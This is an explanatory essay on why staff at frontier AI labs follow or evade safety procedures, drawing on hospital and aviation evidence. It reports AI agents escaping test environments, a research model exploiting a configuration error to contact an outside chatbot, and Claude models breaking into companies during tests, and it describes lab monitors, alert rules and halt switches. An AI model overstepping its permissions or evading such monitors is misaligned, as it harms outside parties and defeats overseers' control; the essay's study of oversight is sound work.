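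Whatever the cause, a lab that monitors a rule for a three-month pilot and then stops could end up with worse compliance than if it had never monitored it. Permanent monitoring is reasonable where it costs little, as with logs of who opens the model weights, but somebody still has to act on the results. Staats and colleagues warn that managers cannot "monitor and forget". In a passage quoted in UCLA Anderson Review, they argue that monitoring has to fit with an organisation's norms, culture and leadership.

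### Audit and feedback

Hospitals often use monitoring to inform staff rather than threaten them. In a method called audit and feedback, someone compares their work with a standard and tells them the results. Alberta's hospitals received such results monthly while proper use of the surgical checklist more than doubled.

Alberta's improvement was far larger than usual. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled the randomised trials of audit and feedback and found that health workers' practice typically improves by only a few percentage points, though some trials found large gains and others found none. Feedback tends to help more when practice was poor to begin with and when it includes a target and a plan for reaching it. Alberta started low and had no comparison group, so the monthly feedback probably explains only part of its improvement.

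Feedback may harm people's own motivation less than payment does, since positive feedback increased motivation in the experiments that Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled. However, a researcher will not always deserve positive feedback.

A lab would have to choose carefully what to measure in a safety review. Telling a researcher that she filed 11 of her 12 forms on time would mainly teach her to file forms on time. It would be more useful to tell her that she found four of the six problems assessors had planted in her last reviews, that the best reviewers found all six, and that she missed both problems that appeared late in a long session. She would then know what to read more closely. She could learn from numbers this small, but they are too noisy to use for deciding her pay.

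### Reporting without blame

Incident reports pose a harder problem, because a lab cannot audit a report that was never written. Punishing reported mistakes mostly gives people a reason to keep quiet. Under blame-free reporting, the organisation promises not to punish people for honest mistakes that they report promptly. American aviation works roughly this way. Pilots who quickly report an unintentional violation to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

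Managers then have to stop treating a low number of reports as success. Suppose a lab has 40 incidents in one year and staff report ten of them. The next year it has 30 incidents and staff report 18. Safety has improved, but a manager who looks only at reports will see them rise by 80%.

A lab that has automatic monitors can use them to estimate how many incidents its staff fail to report. If the monitors detect 30 incidents in a year and staff independently report 12 of them, the staff reporting rate is 40%. If staff report 20 incidents in total, and are just as likely to report the ones that monitors miss, the true number is about 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50. Staff and monitors together found 38 of these, so about 12 escaped both. The real total would be higher if staff mainly report obvious incidents, because monitors are likely to catch those as well.

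The promise has to stop somewhere, or a researcher could break any rule she liked and confess afterwards. These limits seem sensible:

- A lab should not protect someone who falsifies a record, hides an incident or sets out to cause harm.
- Someone who reports a mistake and then knowingly repeats it should not get the same protection again.
- The promise should cover what a person reports, not what investigators find out without her help.
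- It should never excuse the company from its own legal duty to tell a government about a serious incident.

Well-meant workarounds fall in between. The invented researcher who borrowed a colleague's access to test her monitors broke the rule on purpose, so the aviation programme's terms would not cover her. But if the lab dismisses her after she reports it, people will stop reporting borrowed accounts, and the lab will not learn that the review queue is too slow. The lab would do better to end the borrowed access, investigate the queue, and warn her that the next time will count against her.

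Staff have to know these limits in advance. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, and accounts of the dismissals conflict. The dispute itself could make colleagues unsure what they can safely disclose. It would help if the people who receive reports had no say over pay or promotion.

### Promotions, credit, bonuses and computing power

Nobody seems to have tested how any of the four incentives below affects safety work at an AI lab, so the advice on them is conjecture. Experiments in other settings support the advice on computing power most directly and the advice on publication credit least directly.

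A lab controls access to computing power, which researchers may want more than money. It could deduct some from teams that skip reviews, but this risks the same result as the Haifa fine. A team may decide that saving a week by skipping a review is worth losing 1% of its monthly allocation. The lab could instead refuse to start an experiment until its review is complete, as Stanford does with its grants. A team could then no longer skip the review by accepting a penalty, but it could still submit an empty one, so assessors would need to read a random sample and stop any experiment whose review was worthless.

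Tying bonuses to launches is the most obvious way to undermine a review. If each member of a team gets $50,000 for launching a model by June 30, a review that delays the launch until July 3 costs each of them $50,000. As with the two racing teams, the simplest fix is not to count the review time toward the deadline. A lab could also pay part of the bonus six months later and reduce it if serious problems emerge that the review should have caught, but the Medicare experience suggests people might argue over whether the problem was there before they started. A separate bonus for each completed review would probably be a mistake, since incentives were so weakly related to quality in the data Cerasoli and colleagues pooled.

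Promotion is a less direct incentive, because it comes rarely and depends on years of work. It may therefore be less likely to crowd out a researcher's own reasons for following safety rules, if the difference between direct and indirect incentives is real. A promotion committee could read a random sample of a candidate's past reviews along with the papers and models she submits. It should not count the incidents she has reported, because penalising reports would discourage honest ones and rewarding them would encourage trivial ones.

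Publication credit would mean naming people as authors for building a test, finding a flaw in a colleague's model or writing up an incident. This recognition may work more like positive feedback than payment, and it would let careful work help someone's career both inside and outside the lab. But researchers might then write up the incidents that make interesting papers and neglect the dull ones. Putting names on an incident report is also hard to reconcile with a promise not to blame anyone, so whoever made the mistake should be able to choose whether their name appears.

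## Do these findings carry over to AI labs?

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how often researchers at a frontier lab follow its safety procedures. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their policies and, increasingly, accounts of their accidents, but they don't seem to report how often staff skip reviews, copy an earlier model's forms, or ask for exceptions. Without that data, we have to rely on evidence from hospitals, offices and software companies, which applies to some lab rules much better than others.

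### What outside assessments measure

Most outside assessments examine documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria include risk culture, but the assessors could score only what each company had written about it.

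A company with careful staff but thin documents would therefore score badly, and one with an excellent document that its staff ignored would score well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They describe one failure to follow through: xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released its model Grok 4 without the usual document containing them. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, which is how a company would normally check whether its staff follow the rules.

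For its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked companies directly what testing they require before staff use a model widely, and whether outside testers finish before or after that point. One company said that some outside tests came before wide internal use, and another said that they came after. The questions cover the right stage of the work, but the answers are the companies' own accounts of their practice, and researchers may behave differently.

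In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors interview staff, read records of decisions and periodically reassess safety culture, which would come closer to measuring conduct. They define four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the lowest, at which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They also warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

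The outside assessors who began work at OpenAI in November, from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, have narrower access than this. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them without prior approval. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. For now, these assessments are unlikely to reveal much about workarounds, because an employee who wants to describe one may first have to let OpenAI know about the conversation.

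### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI first responded to the July incident by pausing frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case to decide what could restart.

By August 18, when OpenAI described these changes, it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra, a model that might reach the highest risk level for cyberattacks in the company's framework. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

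The company now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs model-written code. It designed its network controls so that a single failure should not give a model internet access. It also expanded its monitoring, which had concentrated on staff use and the largest training runs. Automatic detectors monitor the model continuously and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators.

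OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, although the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. At that rate, monitoring takes 200 of every 1,200 units of computing, so a lab with a fixed supply can do about 17% less research. Researchers have to run smaller experiments or run them later, even though the monitoring takes none of their own time.

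OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Under the second limit, uncertainty is enough reason to stop a test, so a junior employee who wants to pause a senior colleague's run no longer has to prove that something is wrong. In June, before this rule, OpenAI's responders had looked at suspicious activity and advised that stopping the test was not required.

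The 30-minute rule may have had an early test on September 20, when a research model exploited a configuration error during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. If the rule applied, staff took about five times as long as it allowed. But they may not have broken it, since the alert may not have had the highest priority, or they may at first have judged it a false alarm. This single case is the closest thing to a public record of how frontier-lab staff carry out a safety procedure under pressure.

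OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Later that month it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out procedures for research, use by staff and release to the public. A central system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop it. Output also stops if the central system fails. These are safe defaults because nobody has to remember to set them up. But a faster switch would have made little difference on September 20 if staff spent most of the two and a half hours deciding whether to use it.

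The stricter standards have affected releases as well as research. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, among other models, because it did not yet meet them, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

### Did staff break the rules, or did the rules not cover the work?

The companies' accounts of the 2026 break-ins mostly describe missing safeguards rather than disobedient staff. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI wrote that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the July test. OpenAI also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring did not cover every run, in training or elsewhere, in which models used tools. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models broke into three companies during tests while running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions. These arrangements sound authorised,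 and neither company seems to have blamed a researcher for evading a rule.

Researchers can have a good reason to switch some safeguards off. A test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack will underestimate the danger if the model refuses to try. But researchers can run the test without switching off the monitors that watch for an escape. A rule for such tests would let them remove the model's refusals only if the monitoring and isolation stayed in place.

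The obvious weakness of these accounts is that the companies wrote them. They would leave out any workaround that nobody noticed, and a company that let a careless practice become normal might later describe it as a gap in its policy. Court cases may reveal more. California has sued OpenAI, alleging that AI agents escaped from testing environments in at least 80 incidents. The lawsuit could produce internal messages that show what individual employees knew.

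If the accounts are broadly right, the July break-in would have happened even if everyone had followed the rules. The five explanations of resistance would then have little to do with the worst accidents so far, and a lab that focused on persuading staff to follow the old rules would have addressed the wrong problem. Resistance could matter more from now on, because OpenAI now applies rules that slow its researchers down to much more of their work.

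### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic maintained that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced a delay. Amodei explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. The passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) attributes the delay to a higher standard, not to any incident. Amodei had already called for a slowdown in a September essay, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

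In February, Anthropic had weakened its written commitment to pause development, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The November delay was therefore closer to an executive decision than to the automatic result of a rule. Staff may well take the six-week delay as a sign that management is serious, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a researcher who wants to stop a launch next year can't point to it as a commitment, the way an engineer can point to an error budget.

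Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research (work to make AI more powerful). As a mandate, a wait has two advantages over a review. A log can show when researchers first used the model, and every team waits equally long, so no team falls behind a rival by complying.

The value of the two-week wait depends on whether someone examines the model in that time and has the power to extend the wait. The boundary between safety and capabilities research is also blurred, because a method for training models more reliably could serve both. Researchers are more likely to get around the rule by describing a capabilities project as safety research than by starting a day early. An occasional check of what they did with the model in its first two weeks would help to detect this.

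### How labs differ from hospitals and software companies

The studies of hospitals and software companies took place under conditions that differ from those at a frontier lab in at least six ways.

| | Hospitals | Software companies | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of harm | Staff usually know the patient | Users notice failures and complain | Harm often falls on outsiders |
| Feedback from errors | Regular counts of infections and deaths | Crash reports and counts of flaws | Records of small incidents, but none of a catastrophe |
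| Stability of the rules | Often the same for years | Shared tools change gradually | Major changes within months |
| Professional licence | Doctors and nurses need one | Rarely required | Not required |
| Bargaining power of staff | Limited for most | Varies with demand | Very great for a small elite |
| Work done by AI agents | Little of the bedside care | A growing share of programming | A large share of research work |

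The first two differences make it harder to learn from mistakes. Stelling and colleagues argue that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would rule out the gradual improvement that other industries achieved by studying accidents. But the incidents of 2026 suggest that some learning is still possible. If OpenAI has had anything like 80 escapes, it can study many failures that did not end in disaster, much as a hospital learns from infections that patients survive. The evidence is harder to interpret, though. Alan Chan, of the think tank GovAI, told reporters that the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records were "super, super unreliable".

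The case for remedies that rely on habit is weaker at AI labs, because their rules keep changing. Staff in Michigan's intensive-care units had the same five practices for years. OpenAI announced major changes in August, October and November alone, and it considered the framework it had largely written in December 2023 obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Rules built into tools should carry over better than memorised ones, because engineers can update a tool for everybody at once.

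It is less clear how much it matters that AI researchers aren't licensed. A nurse who falsifies records can lose her right to practise anywhere, while a researcher who does the same may lose one job and find another. Licensed staff might comply more than AI researchers under the same rule. But the nurses who wore patients' barcodes on their sleeves had licences too, so the threat of losing one evidently doesn't prevent workarounds when the equipment is bad enough.

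### Researchers who are hard to replace

The most sought-after AI researchers have far more bargaining power than most nurses or office workers. Curi reports that competition for them drove some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and that their employers let them criticise company strategy quite freely in public. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had openly attacked. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers.

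Penalties are less credible when the person breaking the rules is hard to replace. BJC HealthCare could dismiss a few employees over a vaccine and carry on, but a lab might hesitate to lose even one leading researcher to a competitor. A safety reviewer might also hesitate to reject a model if that meant confronting the person the company most wanted to keep.

Bargaining power can also give a researcher less reason to evade a bad rule, because she can get it changed by complaining. Many of the best-known protests have demanded stricter safety. But she may negotiate an exemption for herself instead of a better rule for everyone. A lab could reduce this risk by recording every exemption and having someone outside her team decide whether to grant it.

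Star scientists are few, and most lab employees could not expect their employer to change its policy for them. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in October also suggests that there are limits to what companies will tolerate from their staff. Studies of ordinary office workers may apply better to the engineers who maintain a lab's systems than to its star scientists.

### When AI agents do the work

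In the July break-in, AI agents took the forbidden actions, and this didn't require any human researcher to resist a rule. Psychologists tested reactance theory and self-determination theory on people, and there is no good reason to assume that either describes AI agents. A lab controls its agents through training, permissions and monitoring. As agents take over more of the work, research on human compliance will cover less of what happens in a lab.

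But the decisions left to people may become more important. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has set 10,000 agents to work together on one mathematical problem. A researcher who gives such a group the wrong permissions makes the same mistake for all 10,000 agents at once, whereas a nurse who skips a scan usually endangers one patient.

People also have to respond when a monitor interrupts an agent. OpenAI built a monitor for models that work on long tasks. It can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm is false. Suppose a researcher gets 40 such alarms in a month and two are real. If she clicks "continue" every time without looking, she will be right 95% of the time but miss both real ones. Nurses who overrode their scanners about 20 times for each error caught were in much the same position.

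This part of the hospital evidence probably carries over well, because it concerns people responding to an unreliable machine under time pressure. The remedy is also similar. The lab should reduce false alarms before it lectures anyone about ignoring them, and it could occasionally insert a harmless test alarm to check whether people still look.

### One review and five explanations

Suppose a lab requires a review before staff may use a new model for everyday work. The team that trained the model tests its behaviour, checks whether monitors can detect unsafe actions, and explains anything odd in a set of recorded sessions. Reviewers outside the team then approve the model or send it back. After a year, independent assessors read the files and judge that half the reviews are nearly empty.

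Each explanation of resistance predicts a different pattern in those files and recommends a different repair.

| Explanation | What the lab should find | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened freedom | The worst reviews come from staff who remember using new models without permission, and a shorter form does not help. | Keep the review compulsory, but let teams decide how to carry it out. |
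| Failed internalization | Reviews are good while assessors are checking them and deteriorate afterwards, even in quiet weeks. | Show teams a real failure in one of their own models and have them work out how it could have caused harm. |
| Cost | Teams neglect the slowest parts, especially when they have several reviews to do. | Have software fill in the clerical parts, and shorten the queue. |
| Expert disagreement | People who do everything else carefully leave out the same test and give the same reason. | Plant problems to find out whether the test detects them, and replace it if it doesn't. |
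| Management priorities | Quality falls before launches, and changes when a researcher moves to a different manager. | Leave review time out of deadlines, and require an executive who overrules a reviewer to explain why in writing. |

The fixes can interfere with each other. Someone who attributes the resistance to lost freedom might let teams choose which recorded sessions are read, but a team in a hurry could choose the dull ones. A reasonable compromise is for the team to choose half the sessions and the reviewers to draw the rest at random.

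If staff could not access a model until its review was approved, the review would be much harder to skip, whatever researchers' reasons for resisting it. But teams that used to skip the review might file empty ones instead.

Some of the predictions are hard to tell apart. Reviews could get worse before a launch because the team has too much to do, as the cost explanation supposes, or because managers have made it clear that the launch comes first. The lab could separate these by comparing busy and quiet weeks, with and without a launch approaching. With invented figures, the share of adequate reviews might be:

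| | No launch soon | Launch within a week |
|---|---|---|
| One review that week | 80% | 50% |
| Three or more reviews | 70% | 40% |

Here an approaching launch lowers the share by 30 percentage points and a heavier load by 10. The lab should deal with the launch deadlines first, even if everyone complains about the form. The comparison would still be imperfect because teams may launch their most complicated models under the tightest deadlines.

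Labs have far fewer cases to learn from than hospitals do. A lab would need about 40 reviews with a launch approaching and 40 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30-point difference between them. Detecting a ten-point difference would take about 370 of each, and few labs are likely to review that many models in a year. For the smaller effects, a lab would do better to read 20 of the worst reviews closely and ask the people who wrote them what happened, after promising not to punish them for honest answers.
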